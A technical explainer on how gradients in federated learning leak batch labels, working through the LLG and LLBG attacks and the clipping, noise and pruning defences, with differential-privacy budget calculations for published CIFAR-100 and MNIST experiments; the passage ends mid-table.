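# Gradient noise and clipping as protection against label inference in federated learning, and the limits of local differential privacy

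## How gradients reveal labels, and what clipping and noise guarantee

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. Several hospitals can use it to train a diagnostic model together, and a phone company can use it to improve its keyboard from what customers type, without copying scans or messages to a central store. Each data holder (a client) works out on its own machine how the model should change to fit its data better, and sends only that change to a server. The server combines the changes from many clients into the next version of the model.

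The updates a client sends depend on its data, so someone who receives them can often infer something about that data. Label inference means working out which classes a client's examples belonged to, or how many belonged to each. Input reconstruction means recovering the images, text or sensor readings themselves. Labels need protection too, because in a medical model the label can be the diagnosis, and many reconstruction attacks need the labels first.

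The usual client-side defense is to shrink any update that is too large (clipping) and then add random noise. People often conflate three claims about this defense: that the client added noise, that a formal guarantee puts a numerical limit on what anyone could learn from the upload, and that the noise defeated one particular attack in one experiment. The arithmetic below shows that added noise can defeat an attack in an experiment while providing almost no formal guarantee.

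### One round, and who is watching

The model here is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign each class a probability for a given input. A loss function measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how steeply the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases. Training changes the parameters in many small steps against the gradient.

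Gat and Sharif (2024), in *Harmful Bias*, divide a round of federated learning into four stages. The server chooses some clients and sends them the current model. Each client runs an optimisation procedure on its own data. The clients send back the results, and the server combines them to update its copy of the model. In FedSGD, the simplest variant, a client sends one gradient computed on one batch of examples. In FedAvg, the more common variant, it takes several gradient steps and sends the total change. The derivation below is exact for a single step and approximate for several. Gat and Sharif found that the approximation is good when the steps are small.

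Most research on these leaks assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the uploads it receives. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on shared gradients, contrasts this with a malicious server, which alters the model it sends out so that the returned gradients carry more information. Clients can in principle notice a strangely built model, but not a server that only runs calculations on its own copy of the uploads. The survey counts the model, the gradient and the number of examples behind it among the things an honest-but-curious server already has, so an attack that needs only these is realistic.

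Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022), in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning*, point out that an eavesdropper on a badly secured connection, or someone with partial access to the client's device, may also see the gradient. This section assumes that the server sees each client's upload separately. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, the server sees only the sum of many clients' updates.

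### The bias gradient

The last layer of a classifier gives each class c a score, z_c. It multiplies the outputs of the layer below by a set of weights and adds one more number, the bias b_c. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of classes. The standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class y. Written out, that is

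loss = −z_y + ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

In the slope with respect to one score, z_c, the first term contributes −1 if c is the true class and 0 otherwise. The second term contributes exp(z_c) divided by the sum, which is p_c. The slope is therefore p_c − 1 for the true class and p_c for every other class. The slope with respect to the bias b_c is the same, because b_c is added directly to z_c.

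A client averages this over a batch of B examples. If n_c of them carry label c, and p̄_c is the mean probability the model gives class c over the whole batch, then entry c of the bias gradient is

g_c = −n_c/B + p̄_c.

Because probabilities are positive, g_c must be positive when class c is missing from the batch (n_c = 0). A negative g_c therefore proves that the class is present. A class can also be present when g_c is positive, if its share of the batch is smaller than its mean probability.

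Suppose a model with four classes trains on a batch of ten examples: six of class 1, three of class 2, one of class 3 and none of class 4. Training has barely begun, and the model gives every class a probability of 0.25.

| Class | Examples in batch | −n_c/B | Mean probability | Entry of the bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
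| 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

The gradient signs alone prove that classes 1 and 2 were in the batch, but they don't show that class 3 was present or that class 4 was absent. The server can estimate the number of examples in each class by rearranging the formula as n_c = B(p̄_c − g_c). *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) gives an equivalent form. The server already has B and g_c, and it can estimate p̄_c because it holds the model. An estimate of 0.25 for every class gives counts of 6, 3, 1 and 0, which exactly match the batch.

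The entries add up to zero because the shares n_c/B and the probabilities each add up to one. Unless every entry is exactly zero, at least one is negative, so an unprotected upload almost always proves that a particular class is in the batch. The worst case for the client is a batch in which all examples have the same label. Then exactly one entry is negative, and it identifies the label whatever the size of the batch. Such batches are common when a device trains on sensor readings in the order it recorded them.

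Leaving out the bias terms gives little protection, because the same relation holds for the weights of the last layer, as Wainakh and colleagues had earlier proved. Each weight's gradient equals g_c times an output of the layer below, so it has the same sign as g_c if those outputs are never negative, as in several common designs. They checked this on a randomly initialised network and images of handwritten digits, repeating the test 1,000 times with batches of 2 to 128. No absent class had a negative gradient, but about 18% of the gradients were positive although the class was present, like class 3 above. Gat and Sharif work from the biases, so their method does not require the outputs of the layer below to be non-negative.

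Estimating p̄_c gets harder as training goes on. In an untrained model with many classes, p̄_c is usually close to 1/K, which is almost zero when K is 100 or 1,000. A trained model gives most of the probability to the right class, which cancels part of the signal. Gat and Sharif approximate the gradient entry as −(n_c/B)(1 − v_c), where v_c is the model's average confidence when it correctly predicts class c. They measured average confidences between 0.63 and 0.69 for five trained networks that classify photographs into 1,000 classes, so by their approximation about a third of the original signal is left. The entry shrinks further as the model grows more confident, but a server that can estimate v_c can still correct for the shrinkage.

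### What clipping does, and what noise does

Clipping limits the length of the gradient to a maximum C, called the clipping norm. The length is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries, taken over every parameter in the model. If the length exceeds C, the client multiplies the gradient by C divided by the length. Otherwise, the client leaves the gradient unchanged.

Suppose the full gradient in the example has length 5 and the clipping threshold C is 1. The client multiplies every entry by 0.2, and the four bias entries become −0.07, −0.01, +0.03 and +0.05. The negative entries are still negative, and the first is still seven times the second. Clipping always preserves signs and ratios, because it multiplies every entry by the same positive factor. The counts are a little harder to recover, since the server may not know the factor. But if the server guesses that the class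 with the largest entry was absent, then 0.05 must be the factor times 0.25, so the factor is 0.2 and the server can calculate the counts as before.

Clipping alone therefore does not protect against label inference. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) makes the same point about norm bounding, a version of clipping that other researchers had proposed as a defence against sabotage by clients. The paper notes that the server still receives the updates in the clear.

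Some systems clip each example's gradient separately before averaging. This scales the gradients by different factors, so the average no longer preserves the ratios between classes. A negative entry c still proves that class c is present, because only examples of that class can make the entry negative.

The protection has to come from the noise. The client adds an independent random number to every entry of the clipped gradient, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Clipping is needed because, without a limit on the gradient's length, no fixed amount of noise could be enough for every possible batch.

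With σ = 0.1 in the example, the entry for class 1 is negative about 76% of the time and the entry for class 2 about 54%. The entry for class 3, which is present but rare, is negative 38% of the time, and the entry for class 4, which is absent, 31%. A negative sign no longer proves that a class is present, so a simple attack that reads signs would do badly on this one upload. The client still has almost no protection by the formal measure of privacy.

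### Local differential privacy

The formal measure is differential privacy. In its local form (LDP) the client runs a randomised procedure M on its data and sends only the result. The procedure satisfies LDP with parameters ε and δ if, for any two possible datasets x and x′ and any set S of possible uploads,

P[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) is in S] + δ.

Local differential privacy limits how much more likely the server is to receive a given upload under one client dataset than under another, even if the two datasets are completely different. The privacy budget ε sets this limit, which is a factor of about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. A second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes in which the limit fails. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy.

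This limit is stronger than a successful defence in an experiment because it covers every pair of datasets, including the pair easiest to tell apart, and because it holds under any later processing of the output, including attacks not yet invented. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) prove in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that no such processing can make two datasets easier to distinguish.

Central differential privacy has a similar definition, but the noise is added at a different point. In the version Naseri and colleagues describe, the clients send their updates to the server, which clips them, combines them and adds noise to the combination. Someone who sees only the resulting model then cannot easily tell whether a given client took part, but the server has seen every update without noise. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) argues for adding noise locally because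 central noise does not stop the server from analysing each client's update. A central guarantee therefore does not protect against an honest-but-curious server, however small its ε. A local guarantee implies a central one, as *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) notes, and the central guarantee is the weaker of the two.

NIST, the United States standards institute, describes a shuffling model in which partly trusted intermediaries batch the contributions before passing them on. The shuffling model needs less noise than the local model and more than the central one, but it depends on the intermediaries not colluding with the server.

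A method described as "local" may protect only single records, not all of a user's data. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018) defines LDP over all pairs of values that a user's data could take, and this report uses the same definition. Naseri and colleagues define it similarly, but the algorithm they run on each client clips individual examples, and they state that it protects single records, which is a much weaker guarantee. If a client clips each of ten gradients to C and averages them, replacing one example moves the average by at most 2C/10, while replacing all ten can move it by 2C. The same noise therefore hides a single example ten times better than it hides the make-up of the batch. In experiments by Naseri and colleagues, local noise did not stop attacks that infer a property shared by many of a client's records, which they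 attribute to the record-level guarantee. The mix of labels in a batch is also a property of many records.

### From noise level to privacy budget

How much noise buys how much privacy depends on the ratio of σ to C. After clipping, every gradient has length at most C. The two that differ most have length C and point in opposite directions, so they lie 2C apart. Dong and colleagues show that with Gaussian noise, telling two datasets apart is never easier than telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation one whose centres lie a distance μ apart, where μ is the largest difference divided by the noise level. For one upload, then,

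μ = 2C/σ.

If the two datasets are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test picks the dataset corresponding to the centre nearer the upload. It is right with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Without the upload, a guess would be right with probability 50%.

To get from μ to the more familiar budget, one solves

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

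for ε at a chosen δ. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, prove that this condition is exact: noise at this level meets the (ε, δ) guarantee, and any less noise fails it. With δ at 0.00001 the results for a single upload are these.

| σ/C | μ | ε | Best accuracy at telling two worst-case datasets apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | about 284 | nearly 100% |
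| 0.5 | 4 | about 24 | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | about 10 | 84% |
| 7.5 | 0.27 | about 1 | 55% |

The first row is the setting from the worked example, with σ = 0.1 and C = 1. An ε of 284 permits one dataset to make an upload more likely than another by a factor with more than 120 digits, which is no useful limit. This is consistent with the noise hiding four small bias entries of one particular batch fairly well, because ε also covers pairs of batches whose gradients are long and point in opposite directions, and the noise barely hides the difference between those. The sign-reading attack also uses only those four numbers from the upload.

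For the respectable guarantee in the last row, the noise on each parameter has to be 7.5 times as large as the maximum length allowed for the entire gradient. This noise distorts the gradient more in models with more parameters. Dong and colleagues regard μ up to 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private. On that scale, even σ = C gives less privacy than the borderline value.

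Older work often uses a simpler rule, σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where Δ is the largest difference, here 2C. Its proof covers only ε below 1, and Balle and Wang show that the rule cannot hold for large ε. Using it anyway gives ε = 97 instead of 284 in the first row and 19 instead of 24 in the second, which makes weak protection look stronger than it is. Published budgets also depend on the choice of Δ, so a reader comparing them should check it. Comparing a client's upload with a gradient of zero, meaning no contribution, gives Δ = C instead of 2C and lowers ε at σ = C from 10 to about 4.4.

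Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, argue for quoting μ because a single pair of ε and δ leaves out too much. In one example, an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data and accepts false alarms 10% of the time. The full analysis of that training run shows that the attacker can detect at most 61% of the records that were there, while the best limit available from the (ε, δ) pair alone is 99.95%. Budgets at different values of δ are also not comparable, since a procedure with ε = 8 at a very small δ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at a larger δ. The accuracy column in the table above does not have this problem.

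### Many uploads

A client rarely sends just one update. If it sent the same clipped gradient a hundred times with fresh noise, the server could average the copies, and the noise in the average would be ten times smaller. The general rule has the same form. Dong and colleagues prove that the combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual values, so for T uploads with equal noise

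μ = (2C/σ)·√T.

*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) restates the rule and stresses that it is exact, meaning that no smaller value would be valid in general. It also covers uploads that depend on earlier ones, as in training, where every round starts from a model that past uploads helped shape.

With σ = C, four uploads give μ = 4 and an ε of about 24, the same as a single upload with half the noise. A hundred uploads give μ = 20, and ε is again about 284. Even σ = 7.5C, which gave an ε of about 1 for one upload, gives about 14 after a hundred, with a worst-case accuracy of 91%. The client would need σ = 75C to keep ε at about 1 over all hundred uploads.

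These totals apply when all the uploads draw on the data that need protecting. If a device uses each batch only once, the guarantee for that batch stays at its one-upload value. But clients often want to hide something that recurs, such as an illness or a daily habit, and then the privacy loss adds up across uploads. A budget calculated for a single gradient should therefore count as the best case for a client that keeps training. Naseri and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal, presented as "weak" differential privacy, to add a little noise in every round. Its ε becomes very large when all the rounds are counted.

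### What a guess would have scored

The guarantee limits the worst case, so an experiment can still show what an attack learns in practice. However, an attack's score means little without a baseline. Presence accuracy, for example, is the share of classes that an attack correctly identifies as present in or absent from the batch. With 100 classes and a batch of ten examples, at least 90 classes must be absent, so answering "absent" for every class scores 90% or more without using the gradient.

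Count accuracy, the share of a batch's labels that an attack recovers, counting repeats, has a milder form of the same problem. In the four-class example, someone who knows only the batch size might divide the ten labels as evenly as possible, guessing three each for two classes and two each for the others. That guess gets between five and seven labels right, depending on which classes get three.

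Random guessing gets some labels right, so Wainakh and colleagues compared their attack with guesses that treated all classes as equally common, and counted only a higher score as evidence of leakage. They deliberately used unbalanced test batches, in which half the examples come from one randomly chosen class, a quarter from another, and the rest from any class. Gat and Sharif later adopted this design. Even on these batches, with ten classes and 100 examples, guessing each class ten times recovers about 40 labels. Ten come from each of the two large classes, and the rest are nearly all of the 20 or so examples in the other eight.

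An attack that infers labels from gradients should be compared with a baseline guess that uses everything the attacker knows except the gradient. If the server knows that some classes are more common in the population, the baseline should favour them, since a uniform guess would make the gradient look more revealing than it is. The baseline also affects how effective a defence appears. Naseri and colleagues report that local noise cut the accuracy of a membership attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, from 75% to 55%. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so this 20-point drop removed four fifths of the attack's advantage over chance.

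Under heavy noise, an attack can do worse than guessing without the gradient, because it still relies on gradient signs that the noise has made random. This flaw in the attack gives the client no extra protection, since an attacker who noticed it could ignore the gradient and guess.

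## An early test on handwritten digits

Wainakh and colleagues posted the first version of their label attack, Label Leakage from Gradients (LLG), in May 2021 and the last in January 2022. Earlier attacks worked only in narrow conditions. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen had shown in 2020 that a negative gradient reveals the label, but only for a batch of one example. A 2019 attack called Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG) could handle a few examples at once. It adjusts random inputs and labels until their gradient matches the one the client sent, which is slow and sometimes fails. LLG uses only addition and subtraction, and it works on batches of any size. In one set of experiments, LLG took 54 seconds, compared with 17.4 hours for DLG.

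An early test of the defences used a small network and MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of the digits 0 to 9. The accuracy figures below may not carry over to larger models or harder data.

### How LLG counts labels

LLG reads the last layer's weights, not its biases. For each class c it adds up the gradients of all the weights that feed that class's score. Each of these gradients is g_c times an output of the layer below, so the sum is

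G_c = g_c · (a_1 + … + a_h),

where a_1 to a_h are those outputs, which LLG treats as much the same for every example. Two quantities then describe G_c. The impact m is the change that one more example of class c makes, and it is negative. The offset s_c is the positive amount that the model's own probability for class c contributes, whether or not the class is present.

The attack runs as follows.

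1. List every class whose sum is negative, once each, and subtract m from that class's sum to cancel the example just counted.
2. Subtract the offset from every sum, or skip this step if the offsets are unknown.
3. Find the smallest remaining sum, list that class again and subtract m from it. Repeat until the list is as long as the batch.

An attacker who has only the gradient must estimate m from it. LLG adds up the negative sums, divides by the batch size and multiplies by 1 + 1/K, a correction found by trial and error. In the four-class example above, with a_1 + … + a_h set to 1 for simplicity, the sums are −0.35, −0.05, +0.15 and +0.25. The estimate of m is then −0.05, half its true size. The batch held 6, 3, 1 and 0 examples of the four classes. LLG infers eight examples of class 1 and two of class 2, so it gets eight of the ten labels right.

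The other two versions, LLG* and LLG+, estimate m and the offsets more accurately. LLG* feeds dummy images, such as all-black squares, into a copy of the model in batches that carry a single label, and measures the resulting gradients. LLG+ does the same with real images, using ten batches for each class. In the example, a batch filled with one class gives a sum of −0.75, so the estimate of m is −0.094, and batches of the other classes give an offset of 0.25. With these values, the same three steps return exactly 6, 3, 1 and 0. A curious server can always run LLG* because it holds the model. LLG+ also needs labelled examples of the same classes, which are easy to find for digits but harder for rare diagnoses.

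In Wainakh and colleagues' tests with single-step updates and no defence, LLG+ had a count accuracy above 98% on all four image datasets at every batch size up to 128. LLG and LLG* scored between 77% and 100%. All three dropped to between 55% and 90% when each client sent the total of ten batches. The attack also became less accurate as the model trained, but once the digit model had reached about 93% accuracy, LLG and LLG+ still recovered more than 60% of the labels in batches of eight, compared with about 32% for a uniform guess.

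Step 1 relies on the outputs a_1 to a_h never being negative. That holds for the sigmoid and ReLU functions common in small networks, but not for every design. When Gat and Sharif replaced ReLU in a small network with Tanh, whose outputs can be negative, LLG's count accuracy fell from 82% to 37%. It fell almost to zero against a vision transformer. In both cases, an attacker could still infer the labels from the bias gradient in the same uploads.

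### Noise without clipping

To test the defences, Wainakh and colleagues ran LLG+ against one client's upload from an untrained network, using unbalanced batches of 1 to 128 digits. They then trained the network under each defence to measure how much it harmed the network's performance. Their accuracy figures, in per cent, include gradient pruning, which discards the smallest entries of the gradient.

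| Defence | Model accuracy, single-step updates | Model accuracy, several local steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| Noise only, σ = 0.01 | 93.4 | 94.6 |
| Noise only, σ = 0.1 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Noise only, σ = 1 | at most 10.1 | at most 13.5 |
| σ = 0.1, C = 10 | 89 | 91.2 |
| σ = 0.1, C = 5 | 86.1 | 90.5 |
| σ = 0.1, C = 1 | at most 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Pruning, 20% discarded | 93.4 | 92.8 |
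| Pruning, 40% discarded | 93.7 | 91.6 |
| Pruning, 80% discarded | 91.9 | 89.3 |

Noise alone never reduced LLG+ to the level of random guessing, even at σ = 1, where the model learned almost nothing and its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from picking a digit at random.

One likely reason is that LLG adds up many noisy numbers, and independent noise partly cancels in a sum. Suppose the layer below has 100 outputs of 0.5 each. In a batch of ten, one example moves the sum for its class by −0.1 × 50 = −5. Noise with σ = 0.1 on each of the 100 weights gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. The same example moves the bias entry by −0.1, against noise of 0.1. The signal is therefore five times as large as the noise in the summed weights, but only about equal to it in the bias. This advantage would disappear if the outputs were much closer to zero.

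Adding noise without clipping also gives no finite ε. Wainakh and colleagues acknowledge this. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026), which studies how to identify clients from their gradients, makes the same point.

With single-step updates, the noise hurt the attack less as the batches grew. Wainakh and colleagues traced this to the classes missing from the batch. The sums for these classes are mostly close to zero, so a little noise can turn them negative, and step 1 then lists a class that isn't in the batch. A batch of two digits is missing at least eight classes. If noise flips the sign of two of their sums, LLG adds two false labels to a list that should hold only two. A batch of 128 usually contains nearly all ten digits, so few missing classes can be falsely listed, and two false labels would make up less than 2% of the list. The signal from a class that is present also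 doesn't weaken in larger batches, because it depends on the class's share of the batch.

When clients sent the total of ten batches, the amount of noise had no clear effect on the attack. Ten batches together probably include most of the digits, which again leaves few near-zero sums.

### Noise with clipping

With noise of σ = 0.1, clipping gradients to a norm of 10 changed the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, which suggests that few gradients were long enough to be clipped much. Clipping to a norm of 1 had a large effect. If a gradient has length 5, clipping it to 1 and then adding noise of 0.1 gives the server as much information as adding noise of 0.5 to the full gradient, because the server can multiply the result by five.

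With C = 1 and single-step updates, LLG+ fell below random guessing for batches larger than 16. With several local steps, its count accuracy fell to about 20% for the larger batches. The defense also reduced model accuracy, from 93.3% to at most 52.4% with single-step updates and from 94.5% to 52.5% with several local steps.

An attacker who scores 20% does about half as well as one who guesses uniformly on large unbalanced batches.

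LLG+ may also have failed for a reason unrelated to the noise. The published algorithm does not correct for clipping, and Wainakh and colleagues do not say whether they clipped the gradients from which LLG+ estimates m and the offsets. If they did not, the estimates were too large for the clipped upload. In the four-class example, clipping multiplied the upload's entries by 0.2, to −0.07, −0.01, +0.03 and +0.05. If LLG+ keeps the unclipped values of −0.094 and 0.25, it returns counts of 3, 3, 2 and 2, the same as an even guess, even though the upload contains no noise. A better attacker would rescale first, and *CENSOR* (2025), a paper on defending gradients against input reconstruction, notes that an attacker can estimate the clipping bound from the lengths of the gradients it receives.

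Wainakh and colleagues also measured the attack and the accuracy under different conditions. They tested the attack on an untrained network in a single round, at many batch sizes. They measured accuracy in full training runs, under conditions similar to those of an earlier experiment that used batches of eight. At that batch size, with single-step updates, C = 1 had not brought LLG+ below guessing. If the training runs also used batches of eight, the one that lost some 40 points of accuracy used batches too small for the defence to work.

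### A privacy budget of 11.5

For the clipped version, Wainakh and colleagues report a privacy budget of ε ≈ 11.5 over 100 rounds, at δ = 0.00001. They do not say which of the three clipping norms this budget applies to, and it cannot apply to all of them, because σ stayed at 0.1 while C changed. It is also far below the local ε of even a single upload. At C = 1, the most private of the three settings (σ/C = 0.1), the local ε is about 284, as shown in the earlier table. By Balle and Wang's condition, it is above 5,000 for C = 5 and above 20,000 for C = 10.

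The most likely explanation is that 11.5 is a central budget. Wainakh and colleagues tracked it with the moments accountant, a method from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) that calculates ε from the noise level, the fraction of the data sampled at each step and the number of steps. It gives much tighter totals than older rules. In one example from that paper, it gives an ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the previous method.

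They also say that their clipping and noise follow Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*. That scheme is central, meaning that a trusted curator adds the noise to the sum of the clipped updates. Because the noise is added once to the sum, the scheme can lose little accuracy when there are many clients. Geyer and colleagues reached 96% accuracy on MNIST with 10,000 clients and ε = 8, against 97% without privacy, but only 78% with 100 clients.

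A central calculation for the digit experiment needs three numbers. In the training runs the server picked 100 of 750 clients in each round, so a given client took part with probability q = 100/750, or about 0.133. Each client added noise of 0.1, so the noise in the sum of 100 uploads has standard deviation 0.1 × √100 = 1. With C = 1, the ratio s of that noise to the largest contribution of one client is also 1. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, derive an exact formula for this situation. For any whole number α above 1, compute

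A = the sum over k = 0, 1, …, α of (α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · exp((k² − k)/(2s²)).

The accountant's tail bound, which *Differentially Private Deep Learning with Smooth Sensitivity* (2020) restates, then gives a valid budget for T rounds:

ε = (T · ln A + ln(1/δ)) / (α − 1).

One can use whichever α gives the smallest ε. At α = 3 the four terms are 0.651, 0.300, 0.126 and 0.048, which add up to 1.125, and the logarithm of that sum is 0.1175. Multiplying by 100 rounds gives 11.75, adding ln(100,000) = 11.51 gives 23.26, and dividing by 2 gives ε ≈ 11.6. With α = 2, ε is 14.5, and with α = 4 it is 15.6. For C = 5 or C = 10, the same calculation gives ε above 100.

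The published 11.5 is therefore close to the value from central accounting at C = 1. This does not prove that Wainakh and colleagues calculated it that way, but no local calculation gives a value close to it.

The central figure is small for reasons that don't apply to the server in the paper's own attack. That server receives each upload separately, with noise of 0.1 instead of 1. It knows which clients it picked, so uncertainty about who took part gives no protection against it. The central calculation also takes the largest difference as C, while the local one takes 2C. Over 100 rounds the server would pick each client about 13 times, and if the client were protecting the same data throughout, its local ε would rise from 284 to nearly 3,000. Secure aggregation would bring the real protection nearer to the central figure, but the server would still know who had taken part.

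The budget of 11.5 and the drop in LLG+'s success therefore describe protection against different observers. The budget limits what someone could learn from the combined models, while the drop was measured for one attack on a single upload.

### Pruning

Wainakh and colleagues preferred gradient pruning, in which the client sends only the largest entries of its gradient and replaces the rest with zeros. With single-step updates, discarding 20% of the entries barely affected LLG+. Discarding 80% made the attack less accurate than random guessing for batches of four or more, and the model still reached 91.9% accuracy. With several local steps, discarding 40% had the same effect on the attack for batches of eight or more, and discarding 80% did so at every batch size.

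Pruning involves no randomness, so it provides no differential privacy at any finite ε. In the version tested, the client also keeps the small entries, adds them up over the rounds, and sends them once they have grown large enough. Some of the information therefore reaches the server late instead of staying on the device, and an attack on a single upload doesn't show how much a server would collect over many rounds. The result also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, Gat and Sharif found that discarding 80% of the entries barely reduced LLG's success.

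## A stronger attack on CIFAR-100, and attempts to shield the last layer

Gat and Sharif tested the same kinds of defence on harder data, using a more accurate attack than LLG. Their attack, Label Leakage from Bias Gradients (LLBG), needs only the bias gradient. They ran the defence tests on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, and mostly attacked VGG19, an image network with 19 layers. They also tried removing the bias terms. Other researchers have proposed encrypting the last layer or never sending it.

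### How LLBG and EBI count labels

The bias entry for class c is g_c = −n_c/B + p̄_c, so one more example of class c lowers it by 1/B. LLBG therefore sets m = −1/B, whereas LLG has to estimate this effect from the gradient. LLBG otherwise follows LLG's procedure, but uses the bias entries and no offsets.

In the four-class example, the entries are −0.35, −0.05, +0.15 and +0.25, and m is −0.1. LLBG correctly returns label counts of 6, 3, 1 and 0. By the end it has raised the first three entries to 0.25, the probability that the model gives each class.

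Gat and Sharif also built Empirical Bias Impact (EBI) to find out which of their changes mattered. EBI also uses the bias gradient, but it estimates m much as LLG does, by summing the negative entries and dividing by B. In the example, this gives −0.04 instead of −0.1. EBI then predicts nine examples of class 1 and one of class 2, and gets seven of the ten labels right.

Each test batch held 128 examples in the unbalanced mix that Wainakh and colleagues used: 64 from one class, 32 from another and 32 drawn at random from all 100 classes. Each score below is the count accuracy averaged over 100 batches. Against an untrained VGG19 with no defence, LLBG scored 99.6%, LLG 81.6% and EBI 79.0%.

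The gap comes from the rare classes. The 32 examples drawn at random fall into about 28 classes, most of which get only one. An untrained model gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so a class with one example has an entry of −1/128 + 0.01, or about +0.002, while an absent class has an entry of +0.01. LLBG can tell these two values apart, but EBI almost never lists a class with a positive entry. Its 128 steps of size m add up to exactly the sum of the negative entries, so it has assigned all its labels by about the time it has cancelled those entries. It finds the two large classes, which make up 75% of the batch, and a few classes that happen to appear two or three times, for a total of about 79%.

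LLBG's advantage depends on the untrained model spreading its probability evenly across classes. An untrained ResNet32, another image network, favoured a few classes, and LLBG scored 33% against it, compared with 50% for EBI. For trained models, the attacker multiplies m by 1 − v_c to allow for the model's confidence. Gat and Sharif estimated v_c from ten images of each class and recovered between 78% and 94% of the labels from six trained networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Using 0.7 for every class instead of these estimates, which requires no images, recovered between 75% and 86%. Gat and Sharif ran the noise and clipping tests only against an untrained model.

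### More noise at a fixed clipping norm

In the first of the two sweeps shown here, C stayed at 1 while σ varied. Gat and Sharif also trained a model under each setting, and without any defence the model reached 70.6% accuracy. The last column gives the local ε of one upload at δ = 0.00001, calculated from Balle and Wang's condition because Gat and Sharif state no privacy budget.

| σ | LLG (%) | EBI (%) | LLBG (%) | Model accuracy (%) | Local ε per upload |
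|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6 | 79.0 | 99.6 | 71.3 | none |
| 0.01 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 95.6 | 32.6 | about 20,900 |
| 0.1 | 37.0 | 55.7 | 75.2 | 1.0 | about 284 |
| 0.3 | 21.2 | 29.1 | 56.4 | 1.0 | about 50 |
| 0.5 | 17.4 | 22.3 | 41.8 | 1.0 | about 24 |

From σ = 0.1 upwards, the trained model did no better than picking one of the 100 classes at random. Even the strongest setting has an ε of about 24, which is very weak protection, and LLBG still recovered 42% of the labels. The least noisy setting cut the model's accuracy by more than half and barely reduced the share of labels LLBG recovered.

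Slight noise even helped LLG and EBI. Gat and Sharif explain that some classes in the batch had positive entries, which the noise turned negative, so the attacks began to list those classes. With noise of 0.01, an entry of +0.002 for a class in the batch turns negative about 41% of the time, while an absent class's entry of +0.01 does so only 16% of the time. EBI also began to list some absent classes by mistake, but this did little harm because they mostly replaced surplus copies of the two large classes, which were already errors. LLBG had no surplus copies to replace, so the noise only made it worse.

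At high noise, much of the score may come from a single class. An attacker who knows which class fills half the batch can score 50% by naming it 128 times. LLBG did worse than that at σ = 0.5 and only slightly better at σ = 0.3. The standard deviation of its scores between batches also rose, from less than one percentage point without noise to 13 at σ = 0.5. Scores would be expected to vary more if they depended largely on whether the attack found the dominant class.

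Finding that class is still a leak if the server didn't already know it. Someone who knows only the batch size and spreads the 128 labels evenly over the 100 classes would get about 24% right. But if the server already knows that a clinic mostly treats one disease, LLBG's 42% should be compared with the 50% guess, and it gives no evidence that the server learned anything new from the noisy upload.

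The scores at high noise are also higher than they should be if the noise on each bias entry had a standard deviation of 0.5. The dominant class's entry is about −0.49, while the lowest of 98 entries containing little but noise would typically be about −1.25, so LLBG would usually miss the dominant class and, by a rough calculation, score around 20%. The measured scores fit noise about a third as large, possibly because Gat and Sharif report results for FedAvg, and averaging several noisy steps reduces the noise. If a client clipped and noised ten steps separately and sent their average, the noise would shrink by a factor of 3.2, and ε would be about 133 instead of 24.

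### A smaller clipping norm at fixed noise

The second sweep varied C and kept σ fixed. Gat and Sharif give σ as 0.1 in the text but 0.01 in the table's caption. The caption must be right, because the scores at C = 1 almost exactly match the σ = 0.01 row above, where LLBG scored 95.6%. In the σ = 0.1 row, it scored only 75.2%.

| C | LLG (%) | EBI (%) | LLBG (%) | Model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
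| No clipping | 84.8 | 82.8 | 95.4 | 49.5 |
| 1.5 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 95.5 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 95.5 | 26.4 |
| 0.5 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 70.9 | 16.1 |
| 0.1 | 41.8 | 62.9 | 33.2 | 3.8 |

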